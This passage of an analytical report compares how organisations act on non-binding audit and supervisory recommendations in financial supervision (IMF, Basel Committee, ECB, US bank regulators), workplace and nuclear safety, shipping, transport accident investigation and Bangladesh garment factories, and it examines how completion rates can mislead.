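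Official accounts of the same work can also conflict. In its review of 2022/23, the ICO reported that the department had launched an online data protection portal for learners, parents and school staff in February 2023. In October 2023, the department listed a portal with the same name and much the same contents among the projects it would start developing that year. In 2025 it reported that it had published guidance on the government's website instead of setting up a portal. An early version may have existed in February 2023, but anyone who relied on the ICO's review would have counted the portal as finished.

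## Follow-through in financial supervision

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes more detail than the Department for Education did. For some of the financial systems it examines, it lists the main recommendations from its previous assessment and gives the status of each. Assessments are usually at least five years apart, so the lists also cover changes that take years to carry out.

### Who has to take part in the IMF's assessments

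The IMF started its Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Its staff examine whether a country's banks could survive a severe shock, how well the authorities supervise them, and whether the country is ready to deal with a failing bank. The World Bank also takes part in developing countries. At the end of its last visit, the team gives the authorities its recommendations in a confidential document, according to the IMF's overview, *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*. The team then writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board. The IMF presumes that it will publish this report, but the country can refuse.

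Assessments were at first voluntary for every country. By 2006, 20 to 25% of the countries whose financial systems mattered most to the rest of the world had not had one, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Evaluation of IMF finance assessments* (2006), which summarises a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. In 2010, after the global financial crisis, the IMF's Board made assessments mandatory for 25 jurisdictions. The list grew to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021, of which 32 are due for an assessment every five years and 15 every ten.

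Other countries still volunteer, including Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan, which requested the assessments they received under the 2025 programme. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) counted 39 voluntary assessments among the 71 completed since its previous review in 2014. Countries that applied waited about a year on average for their assessments to begin.

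Countries are on the mandatory list because of how much damage their financial troubles could do elsewhere. IMF staff decided against choosing countries by how likely they were to have a crisis, partly because naming a country as high-risk could alarm the markets. The countries that must take part are therefore not necessarily those with the weakest supervision. Refusals leave a much smaller gap in coverage than they did in the ICO's private-sector audits. By the end of 2020 the IMF had assessed 157 member countries at least once, which together held 99.7% of the world's financial assets.

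A country on the mandatory list must allow the assessment but can disregard the advice. The programme's recommendations are therefore non-binding for these countries as well as for volunteers.

### What the authorities say they have done

In a 2019 survey for the IMF's review, 54% of responses from national authorities rated the recommendations mostly implemented, 43% partially implemented and 3% mostly not implemented. In 2014, 30% had chosen "mostly implemented". The IMF staff who lead the regular economic consultations with each country were less positive. They considered about three-quarters of the recommendations partially or mostly implemented, and 10% mostly not implemented.

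The 54% is a share of responses, not an implementation rate. An authority could reasonably have chosen "mostly implemented" after finishing 11 of 20 recommendations, or 19. The improvement since 2014 is encouraging, but it also relies on the authorities' opinion of their own work.

According to their own authorities, jurisdictions that volunteered for assessment had implemented slightly more recommendations than those with systemically important financial sectors, which have to take part. But IMF teams that returned for later assessments found slightly lower implementation among the volunteers. Volunteers may have rated themselves more generously. The comparison is also a weak test of whether compulsion matters, because some of the original assessments probably date from before 2010, when participation was voluntary for every country.

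The two groups gave different reasons for not carrying out recommendations. Systemically important jurisdictions most often said that they disagreed with the advice on technical grounds. The others more often said that the assessment was too recent or that they lacked the capacity. Across all countries, political obstacles were the most common reason, particularly where a recommendation required new legislation.

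An organisation that disagreed with the ICO's auditors could reject a recommendation, and the ICO counted these rejections. The IMF's main reports had no separate section for such disagreements until the 2021 review introduced a short one on the authorities' views. Before then, readers might not have been able to tell whether a government had considered the advice and rejected it or had forgotten about it.

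The IMF, too, gives less attention to its recommendations as time passes. Caprio (2019), in *Assessing the FSAP*, reports that national authorities regard the assessments as rigorous, although their quality varies. According to the IMF, he also found that its regular country reports refer to an assessment much more in the year it takes place than in the year after. This is partly because analysis of financial risks goes out of date quickly. But a recommendation to change the law can take years to carry out, and the IMF may have stopped asking about it by then.

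Even an accurate implementation rate would not measure the IMF's influence. Oura and Towe (2021), in a background paper to the 2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review, point out that the rate overstates this influence when the IMF recommends something the authorities were already planning, and understates it when the advice starts a useful debate but has not yet led to change.

Moldova shows why it is hard to attribute reforms to an assessment's recommendations. The country was previously assessed in 2014, the year of a banking crisis, and volunteered for another assessment, which the IMF completed in 2026. In between, the authorities had "notably improved bank oversight", according to the IMF's *Republic of Moldova Financial System Stability Assessment* (2026). The crisis would have given them a strong reason to do so even if the IMF had recommended nothing.

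### The euro area from 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the IMF assessed the euro area as a whole. Its recommendations went to the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks, to other specialist authorities, and to the European Union institutions that propose and pass banking law. Each recommendation had a deadline of up to five years. The IMF's *Euro Area Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) gives the status of 26 key recommendations after all the deadlines had passed.

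The authorities had fully implemented seven of the 26, or 27%. They had partially implemented nine and had not implemented ten. The assessment was mandatory, so this is not the record of a volunteer, and the list leaves out less important recommendations. The results also differ greatly according to who had to act:

| Who had to act | Implemented | Partially implemented | Not implemented | Total |
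|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU lawmakers or the European Commission, alone or with others | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Only supervisors, central banks and other specialist authorities | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 7 | 9 | 10 | 26 |

The specialist authorities completed more than half of the recommendations they could handle among themselves. For example, the IMF wanted banking supervisors to share more information with the authorities that combat money laundering. The ECB set up a coordination team by the end of 2018, and in January 2019 it signed an agreement to exchange information with nearly 50 national authorities.

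Recommendations that involved lawmakers or the Commission fared much worse. The IMF had called for a common deposit insurance scheme, which would protect savers across the euro area, but finance ministers had stopped working on it in 2022. It had also called for a backstop for the fund that helps to deal with failing banks. The governments agreed on a €68 billion credit line, but it required a treaty change. Because one country had not ratified the change, though all the others had, the IMF recorded the recommendation as not implemented.

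Several recommendations also depended on the same piece of work, as in the police audits. The IMF mentions one draft law on failing banks and deposit insurance under five of the 26 recommendations, and the EU was still negotiating it in mid-2025. Passing the law could improve the status of several recommendations at once, but it would not complete all five because it covered only part of what the IMF had asked for.

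Even the most urgent recommendations were often not fully carried out. The IMF wanted five implemented within a year, but seven years later the authorities had fully implemented two and partially implemented three. Of the 13 due within one to two years, they had fully implemented three and partially implemented four. The IMF rated the other six as not implemented, including the backstop that one country had not ratified.

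The status labels do not always show how much has changed. The IMF had advised the ECB to look ahead more systematically for signs that banks might run short of cash. The IMF rated this advice as partially implemented, although the ECB had only "taken note" of it, said that it already did some of this, and left further steps for future work. The IMF also recommended that the ECB have an explicit mandate for financial stability. The ECB's response was close to a rejection, as the authorities considered the existing treaty sufficient.

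The IMF's advice may have had little influence on one of the seven completed recommendations, which called for rules on how banks value the property that secures their loans. As evidence that the authorities had implemented it, the IMF cites guidelines from 2017, the year before it made the recommendation, and later legislation. Oura and Towe warn that an implementation rate overstates the effect of advice in cases like this.

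### Correcting bank rules before the report is final

The IMF's 2018 assessment also advised the EU to close the gaps between its banking rules and international standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had identified some of these gaps four years earlier. The Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. The standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own rules.

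The Basel Committee organises peer assessments to check whether members have done this. The assessors compare a jurisdiction's rules with the agreed standard and list the deviations. According to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, the programme covers 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets.

Jurisdictions have often corrected deviations while the assessment was still going on. Investment Executive reported that the Committee found more than 1,000 deviations in its first round of reviews of all its members, and that members corrected most of them during the assessments. Even if "most" means just over half, that would be well above the euro area's record on the IMF's advice.

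The chance of a cleaner published report probably explains part of this, because a deviation does not count against a regulator that amends the rule before publication. The work may also have been easier. With 1,000 deviations counted, many are likely to be details that a regulator can fix by redrafting a rule. Data protection auditors could offer the same incentive by holding back the final report for a few weeks, although an organisation can redraft a policy in that time more easily than it can train its staff.

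Corrections made before a report is final make later follow-up figures look worse. Suppose assessors find 40 deviations and the regulator corrects 35 of them before then. If it leaves the other five alone, a follow-up of the published report will show an implementation rate of zero, even though the regulator fixed 88% of what the assessors found.

The remaining deviations can last a long time. The Committee has published follow-up reports on what members had done or planned to do about their deviations by the end of 2018. The assessed authorities wrote these reports themselves, according to *Basel Committee Publishes Follow-Up Reports*, a notice from ISLA, a securities lending trade association.

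Three deviations that the Committee identified in the EU in 2014 were still in place in 2025. They concern how banks treat the insurance companies they own, how much capital banks need for loans to small businesses, and which transactions require capital to cover the risk that a trading partner's credit weakens.

The EU had also moved further from the standards in some respects. *Detailed Assessment of Observance* (Narain, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an IMF study of European banking supervision, credits the EU with passing the last parts of the Basel reforms into law, which some comparable jurisdictions had not done. But the same legislation introduced new deviations, some of them permanent. The EU also postponed new rules on banks' trading activities by a year because of other jurisdictions' decisions. Narain and colleagues consider the combined effect on capital requirements material.

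This suggests that some governments do not carry out a recommendation because they have decided against it. Lower capital requirements for small-business loans benefit borrowers and banks, and a government may hesitate to remove them while competing countries are relaxing their own rules. More follow-up visits would be unlikely to change such a decision.

### Informal findings at American banks

Bank supervision is not voluntary auditing, because banks cannot refuse an examination. But supervisors often ask for changes without issuing a formal order, and banks' responses are evidence of how organisations treat requests backed by legal power.

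In the United States, the main tool of this kind is the "matter requiring attention", in which an examiner identifies a weakness and tells the bank's management and board to correct it. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes these findings as non-binding but says that they "often operate as de facto mandates". A bank that ignores one will face its examiners again, and they can recommend formal enforcement.

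The think tank considers this a flaw in the system, because examiners can in effect impose requirements that no law or regulation contains. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, banks and their trade groups had complained for years that examiners were inconsistent. They also objected that examiners were issuing more and more of these findings, and that some had little to do with serious financial risk or a clear breach of the law.

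In October 2025 two of the three main federal bank regulators proposed a rule to restrict "matters requiring attention". These regulators were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. They finalised the rule on 27 August 2026 and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

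The rule sets uniform standards for when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention. It also defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for much formal enforcement, as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has already caused serious financial harm or, if it continues, is likely to harm the bank materially or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC (2026) explained that the regulators want examiners to put serious financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation.

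Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", for which the rule sets a separate standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). These are suggestions, and a bank does not have to follow them.

The Federal Reserve, the third regulator, did not join the rule. It has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation, so banks supervised by the Federal Reserve have less assurance that the change will last.

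The best argument for the reform is that a long list of findings divides management's attention. A bank with 60 open items, most of them about paperwork, may finish the easy ones first and leave a dangerous one until last. If examiners raise only what matters, the bank has fewer excuses for delay. The rule also makes it clearer which requests a bank may decline, which is often unclear in the ICO's reports.

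The main risk is delay, because poor processes often come before financial losses. A bank whose managers do not measure risk properly can stay profitable for years. An examiner who has to connect a weakness to likely material harm may have to wait for more evidence, and by then the problem may be harder to fix. The examiner could still tell the bank about the weakness in an observation, but the bank could put off acting on it.

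The rule had been in force for only about a month by early December 2026, too short to show whether banks act more quickly on the findings that remain. Later completion rates may be hard to compare with those of earlier years, because if examiners turn the simplest findings into observations, the remaining ones will be harder on average. The rate could then fall even if banks work as fast as before.

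### The European Central Bank's backlog

The ECB also asks banks for changes before it legally requires them. Its supervisors record each weakness as a "finding" and ask the bank to take one or more "measures" to correct it. If the bank does not do so adequately and on time, the supervisors can impose a binding requirement and then take enforcement action, which may include periodic penalty payments.

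The ECB has recently distinguished more clearly between advice and obligation. In June 2026 it announced that, after reviewing about 130 supervisory publications, it was discontinuing around 40. According to PwC Legal, it stated expressly that its supervisory expectations, which describe good practice for banks in general, are non-binding. It reserves binding measures for more serious problems. The ECB (2025) reported using them for severe weaknesses found during on-site inspections and in comparisons across banks.

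By the end of 2025, the large banks that the ECB supervises directly had about 12,000 measures outstanding, or around 100 each (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026, *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter). These measures address weaknesses ranging from very minor to very serious. The article does not give how long banks take to complete a measure, or compare how they respond to requests with how they respond to binding requirements.

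The backlog had begun to shrink. In 2025 the ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created, and by August 2026 the total had fallen by another 600. These are net figures, so they are a poor measure of how much work banks finished. A fall of 1,200 could result from closing 1,200 measures and creating none, or from closing 6,200 and creating 5,000.

The ECB has also changed what banks must do to close a measure. Since 2025, banks have been able to close low-severity measures themselves once they have acted, without sending documents or waiting for a supervisor to check. The ECB is extending this approach to low-severity findings about the models banks use to calculate risk, which previously needed confirmation from the bank's internal auditors or model validators. This is a sensible way to free supervisors for more serious problems, but some of the fall in the backlog may reflect lighter checks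 rather than faster repairs.

How long the most severe findings stay open matters more than the number of open measures. Narain and colleagues reported that some of the most severe findings had been outstanding for long periods, and that some banks had struggled with the same issue for several years. They concluded that the ECB needed to explain more clearly what it wanted. Its annual letters to banks were often long and legalistic, which made it hard to tell which problems took priority. They also recommended stronger pressure on banks that repeatedly failed to fix a problem.

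The ECB already had the power to apply that pressure but had rarely used its enforcement tools, except on climate-related risks. In 2020 it published its expectations of how banks should manage those risks. In 2022 it gave each bank a series of deadlines running to the end of 2024. Where banks fell short of legal requirements, it issued binding decisions and threatened periodic penalties if they missed a further deadline.

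Narain and colleagues list climate risk among the areas where the ECB's attention had improved banks' risk management. But the ECB had also improved banks' practices on credit and liquidity risk, where it rarely used enforcement tools. So the threat of penalties may have done less to improve banks' handling of climate risk than the close attention that came with it. For a time, though, a few supervisory teams focused almost exclusively on climate and gave less attention to more traditional risks.

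The ECB was due to begin a one-off review of all its open measures in October 2026, based on how severe, old and relevant each one is. Supervisors will be able to stop following up findings that no longer matter much to a bank's safety. The bank will still be responsible for fixing the weakness, but the ECB may never find out whether it has done so.

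## Follow-through after safety inspections and peer reviews

An American employer that ignores a health hazard evaluation risks less than a bank that ignores its supervisor. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, carries out these evaluations when someone reports a possible danger to workers' health, such as solvent fumes or lead dust. It recommends changes but cannot order them. NIOSH sends its reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. But NIOSH told an outside review in 2007 that OSHA had not historically used the reports to bring cases against employers. Of the safety inspections with published results, these evaluations are probably the most similar to a voluntary data protection audit.

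NIOSH evaluations are not always voluntary for the employer. A union can request one, and so can an employee who speaks for at least two colleagues. NIOSH has a legal right to enter many workplaces to look for health hazards, but needs the employer's permission to examine accident risks or physical strain. *Occupational Health Hazards*, a review of NIOSH investigations from 2000 to 2020, found that employers initiated 42%, employees 28.5% and unions 15.5%. NIOSH's results do not separate employers that asked for an evaluation from those whose staff did.

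### What workplaces did after a health hazard evaluation

According to its *Followback Program*, NIOSH has followed up its evaluations since 2000. It sends questionnaires to managers and employee representatives after the first visit, after the final report and again about a year later. In the last one, it asks what has happened to each recommendation.

By 2007, a total of 289 respondents had said they knew something about the status of a recommendation. Of these, 62% said the employer had taken action and 12% said it planned to. "Taken action" includes partial implementation, so at most 62% reported full implementation. NIOSH did not check the answers, and it found that people at the same workplace sometimes disagreed about what had been done.

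The type of recommendation made a large difference:

| Type of recommendation | Respondents reporting action |
|---|---|
| Housekeeping, such as cleaning up a hazardous substance | 85% |
| Protective equipment, ventilation and other engineering controls, changes to working practices, communication, exposure monitoring | 50 to 75% |
| Medical surveillance, meaning health checks on exposed workers | Under 50% |

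An employer can clean a workshop in a day but has to pay for health checks year after year. A report that mostly recommends housekeeping would therefore probably show a high rate of follow-through even if the employer did nothing about the most expensive problem.

Employers seem to have acted fastest on advice they received in person. NIOSH's team meets managers and workers at the end of a visit and gives preliminary advice. Of 212 respondents, 88% said the employer had implemented this advice before the final report arrived. It may have been easier to follow than the report's recommendations.

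About 40% of the people NIOSH surveyed did not reply. If none of their workplaces had acted, the 62% would fall to about 37%, and if all of them had, it would rise to about 77%. These estimates assume that the last questionnaire's response rate was close to the overall rate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the programme in *Impacts of the Health Hazard Evaluation Program* and accepted the survey as important evidence, although "not rigorously confirmed as representative".

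The results also depend on who replies. Of the managers who answered, 88% agreed with the investigators' conclusions, compared with 61% of other staff. Employers were less likely than employees to believe that a hazard existed, and those who did believe it rated the hazard as less severe. A manager who thinks the problem was minor may therefore regard a small change as sufficient when a worker who still breathes the fumes might report that nothing has been done.

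Site visits could settle such disagreements, but NIOSH needs the employer's consent to return. Over two years it asked 13 facilities for permission to visit, and eight agreed. Managers at the other five mostly feared that a visit would be disruptive and might create new problems. Implementation varied among the eight, which NIOSH considered too few and too different to support a general rate. The refusals are a second selection effect, because an employer can cooperate with the original investigation and then decline to have its response checked.

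One of NIOSH's examples does include a follow-up check. In 1993 the US Forest Service asked NIOSH to investigate health complaints about the paint its staff used to mark trees. The investigators advised the Forest Service to switch to a waterborne paint with less solvent. It did so, and in 1998 asked NIOSH to test the new paint. The investigators found only trace or undetectable amounts of the chemicals. The case may not be typical, however, because the Forest Service volunteered both times and NIOSH chose the example to show what the programme could achieve.

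More recent results are not much more informative. NIOSH's *Survey Results* reports that from 2013 to 2017, 76% of 130 workers and employers said the workplace had made changes based on NIOSH's recommendations. This is not necessarily an improvement on the earlier 62%, because that survey asked about specific recommendations, whereas an employer that made one change out of ten could count towards the 76%. The sample is also small for a programme that had responded to 17,718 requests by April 2026, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. Most of those requests probably led to a letter, not a visit. NIOSH now receives about 250 requests a year and visits about a quarter of the workplaces concerned, according to Learn Laws' *CDC Invites Public Comment on Extension of Critical Workplace Health Hazard Evaluation* (2026).

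### Voluntary visits with compulsory repairs

OSHA also funds free visits for employers that want advice, but these employers are less free to ignore it. The visits are part of the On-Site Consultation Program, which started in 1975 and now covers every state. State agencies deliver them, and the federal government pays 90% of the cost. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the program averaged nearly 24,000 visits a year over the past decade, 98% of them to sites with 250 or fewer employees.

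An employer can decline a consultation visit, and a visit does not trigger an OSHA inspection or a fine. But if the consultant finds a serious hazard, the employer must correct it by an agreed date, or the state's consultation programme can refer the case to enforcement officers. Less serious findings are only advisory. As an incentive, employers who meet certain conditions can qualify for an exemption from inspections (OSHA, 2025).

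The ICO can also enforce the law after a voluntary audit, but only if it decides to start a new process. An employer that invites an OSHA consultant knows from the start what will happen if it misses the deadline for correcting a serious hazard.

A correction rate for serious hazards would therefore mean something different from the ICO's completion rate. It should be close to 100% in any state that runs the scheme properly, because employers who don't correct these hazards risk an inspection. A high rate would be good evidence that the threat of inspection works, but not that employers follow safety advice in general. The number of extended deadlines and referrals would be more informative, as would the correction rate for less serious hazards, which employers don't have to correct.

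New Jersey's consultation service for public-sector workplaces made 150 initial visits and 70 follow-up visits in the 2025 financial year and identified 323 serious hazards, or about two for each initial visit, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *PEOSH Consultation and Training*. The figures do not include a correction rate. Because the service made fewer than half as many follow-up visits as initial ones, it presumably relied on documents or the employer's word for some corrections, unless many sites had nothing serious to correct.

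The design may discourage employers who suspect a hazard that would be expensive to fix from inviting anyone who could find it. A purely advisory service would give them less reason to stay away, but it would also have less influence once inside.

### Invited reviews of nuclear plants

On paper, nuclear operators have a better record of carrying out recommendations than the employers NIOSH surveyed, and outside experts check that record on site. Since 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear plants at the invitation of the host country. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency and the host agree on which areas to examine. The team compares the plant's practices with the agency's safety standards, then makes recommendations and suggestions. A mission is not a regulatory inspection, and the national regulator remains responsible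 for enforcing the law.

According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, three to five team members return about 18 months after an OSART mission to interview staff, read documents and visit the plant. They then grade each recommendation or suggestion as resolved, satisfactory progress or insufficient progress. This is a stricter check than the ICO's follow-ups of police forces, in which the forces graded their own work.

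The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018 and reported that operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of the findings. The agency concluded that operators act promptly. But like the ICO's 96%, the figure combines finished and unfinished work, so the share of findings resolved could be 90% or 40%.

Reports on individual missions show why the split matters:

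- At Kozloduy in Bulgaria, a team returned in June 2014 and found every item either resolved or making satisfactory progress, according to NS Energy.
- At Mühleberg in Switzerland, a team reached the same result 20 months after the first mission, as NS Energy also reported.
- At the French utility EDF, some suggestions from a 2014 review had reached "satisfactory progress" but still required more time and work. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA mission says EDF needs further safety improvements* mentions training and the analysis of past incidents.
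- At the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, two findings from a 2018 review still needed more time and effort, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom improves operational safety, says IAEA*.

"Satisfactory progress" is still better evidence than "in progress" on a police force's action plan, because independent specialists have seen the work and judged its pace acceptable. Some changes at a nuclear plant may also take more than 18 months to do properly. The IAEA's *Safety improvements found after follow-up INSARR missions (2010-2020)* reported a similar result for research reactors, whose operators had implemented, or made significant progress on, about 90% of recommendations.

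The plants in the analysis may be more cooperative than nuclear plants in general, because their countries invited the first mission and hosts generally have to invite the follow-up too. The 35 follow-ups average five a year, while the agency says it conducts six to eight missions a year. The two figures may not cover quite the same period, but some plants probably had a mission and no follow-up. If those plants made little progress, the 95% figure would be too high. The agency's director of nuclear installation safety also urged countries that had not hosted a mission recently to do so, which suggests that some operators rarely face this kind of review.

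### Making shipping audits mandatory

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, also used to need an invitation to audit its member states. Its treaties set safety and pollution standards, but member states have to enforce them on ships that fly their flags or visit their ports. In November 2003 its assembly adopted a voluntary scheme to audit how well states did this, according to IMO's *Historic background*. The assembly later voted to make the scheme mandatory. Lloyd's List's *IMO to make controversial audit scheme mandatory* called the decision significant, although it would take several years to come into force. Mandatory audits began in 2016.

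According to the World Meteorological Organization's *International Maritime Organization Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS)*, member states agreed to audits that would monitor all of them because shipping treaties bring their full benefits only if every state carries out its obligations. A voluntary scheme is badly suited to this purpose, because a state that neglects its ships has good reason not to volunteer, and those ships can still collide or leak oil in other countries' waters.

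Making the audits mandatory left states much less room to refuse them. At the end of the first mandatory cycle, the IMO announced that it had audited 168 member states, or 94% of its membership, by August 2026 (IMO, 2026). The status of most findings did not change, because the treaties already bound the states that had joined them. Each audited state still had to write its own plan to correct what the auditors found.

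It is much harder to establish whether states have corrected more of their failings since 2016. The IMO's published summaries do not name the audited states, and they list corrective actions "taken or proposed", according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. They would include both a government that has hired more ship inspectors and one that has only promised to, so they cannot show whether follow-through has improved.

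Even if a completion rate for the mandatory audits were published, it would be hard to compare with the voluntary period's rate, because the mandatory audits include states that were reluctant to volunteer. A fairer comparison would follow only the states that had volunteered, across both periods.

The IMO plans to start a second audit cycle in July 2027, in which it will monitor states continuously and use risk to decide which ones to audit first. If the IMO also records when each state finishes a corrective action, those records could show whether states follow through, which ten years of mandatory audits have not established.

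### Advice after transport accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate accidents without an organisation's consent, but it can't make anyone follow its recommendations. It sends these to regulators, manufacturers and transport operators. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department contains most of the transport regulators, must by law reply formally within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, but does not have to agree with it.

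The NTSB grades the replies and keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, which "usually takes several years", according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. It closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the work is complete and meets the recommendation, and it has a separate category for recipients that did more than it asked. An operator at the Romanian nuclear plant Cernavoda said it had sometimes gone beyond the IAEA's recommendations, but none of the IAEA's three grades covers this. However, the IAEA sends reviewers to check what was done, while the NTSB's definitions rely on the recipient's own response.

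The NTSB's acceptance rate hardly changed between 1988 (80.5%) and 2008 (82.2%), and never exceeded 82.5% in that period, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). The rate is so steady that it is probably cumulative, in which case one bad year would barely affect it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has also claimed that it and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time, as Pimentel reported in the aviation magazine *Flying*. The action itself may come years after they agree.

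The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, a success rate of 90%. The board's website gives 67 and 9 for the same year, apparently because it counts differently, but the rate is almost the same. Neither rate includes recommendations that are still open, and an agency can keep one open for years by disagreeing with it.

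The figures for individual regulators show how misleading this can be:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
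| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The road safety regulator responded acceptably to all five of its recommendations that the NTSB closed, but unacceptably to another 62. The 197 open recommendations built up over many years, so it would be wrong to calculate a rate by combining them with the 2025 closures. But at that year's pace of 43 closures, these agencies would need more than four years to clear them, even if the NTSB made no new recommendations.

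InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis by journalists of the NTSB's database since 2000, found that the NTSB had made 1,396 recommendations to the FAA. It had closed nearly 25% of them as unacceptable or replaced them with new recommendations after a later crash. These outcomes differ, since a replacement may improve on the original. But if a second crash led to the same advice, the first recommendation had not achieved its purpose.

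Even a disaster does not guarantee agreement on safety recommendations. In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The Secretary of Transportation acted at once on urgent recommendations that the NTSB issued that March. The final report, published early in 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps.

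Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Homendy said it could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. To carry out this recommendation, the FAA would have to write a rule that imposes costs on aircraft owners. In this way it resembles the IMF's recommendations to EU lawmakers, which were also much harder to complete than changes within a single agency.

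Manufacturers can sometimes carry out a recommendation simply by issuing new guidance. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board, because part of the mechanism that controls its pitch had come apart. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring at every repair, gave clearer assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board closed its three recommendations because De Havilland had done what the board asked, although mechanics still have to follow the manual.

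The NTSB can close a recommendation when the recipient has only issued advice to others. After a pipeline leaked oil off California in 2021, the NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt a formal safety management system. The regulator carried out the recommendation in March 2025, but the bulletin was itself non-binding, so its benefit depends on how many operators follow it.

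Organisations also make changes before anyone recommends them, as they do with other audits. The NTSB, which calls these changes "safety actions", recorded 356 of them in 2025, 84% more than the year before. For example, after a light rail train overran its stopping point at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

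### Factory repairs in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which legally bound the brands to act on inspectors' findings. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that helped to create the Accord, the 217 signatory brands had to require renovations at their supplier factories, help to pay for them where necessary, and stop buying from factories that missed their deadlines.

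The Accord bound the brands, not the factory owners. An owner could refuse to install fire doors without breaching it, but would then lose customers. Losing customers was probably a stronger threat than most regulators can make in a voluntary audit.

Early progress was still slow. About three years after the Rana Plaza collapse, factories had fully completed only two of the Accord's 1,667 repair plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*. Inspectors had found that many repairs were needed, and the brands were reluctant to share the cost. One factory later said the Accord had paid 75% of the cost of a fire detection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The Accord chose to publish this testimonial, so it may not be typical.

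The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* reports that by January 2023, factories had corrected 91.32% of the problems found in the first inspections, but only 500 factories were fully compliant. That is fewer than 30% of the more than 1,700 factories the Accord had handed over to its successor, the RMG Sustainability Council.

Both figures can be right because each factory had a long list. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations since 2013, or roughly 70 per factory. A factory that had fixed 69 of 70 would have a completion rate of almost 99% but still not be fully compliant. If the last item was a sprinkler system, workers could still be in serious danger. The ICO's totals could hide the same pattern because they count recommendations, not organisations.

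*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) argues that the Accord succeeded because it was legally binding, gave workers' representatives real power and made brands stop buying from unsafe suppliers. The best available comparison is with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate programme whose members included Gap. Three years after the collapse, the Alliance had finished 24 repair plans, or 3% of its total, while the Accord had finished two. The Alliance's final report claimed that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, according to Just Style, a clothing industry publication.

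The Alliance therefore did at least as well on these measures, but this does not show that a legal obligation is unnecessary. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* explains that factories that failed to comply could not work with the member companies of either programme. Both programmes used the same commercial threat, so the Alliance's recommendations were not purely advisory. The Accord's contract may have made its brands more likely to carry out that threat, but the contract's effect cannot be isolated from the repair figures. The Alliance also had about half as many factories as the Accord, and the two programmes may have judged repairs differently.

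NIOSH's 62% is closer to a follow-through rate for purely advisory recommendations, but comparing it directly with the 91% in Bangladesh would be misleading. American respondents reported whether an employer had taken any action, about a year after the report. The garment factories had nearly ten years to act, risked losing their customers and could get financial help.

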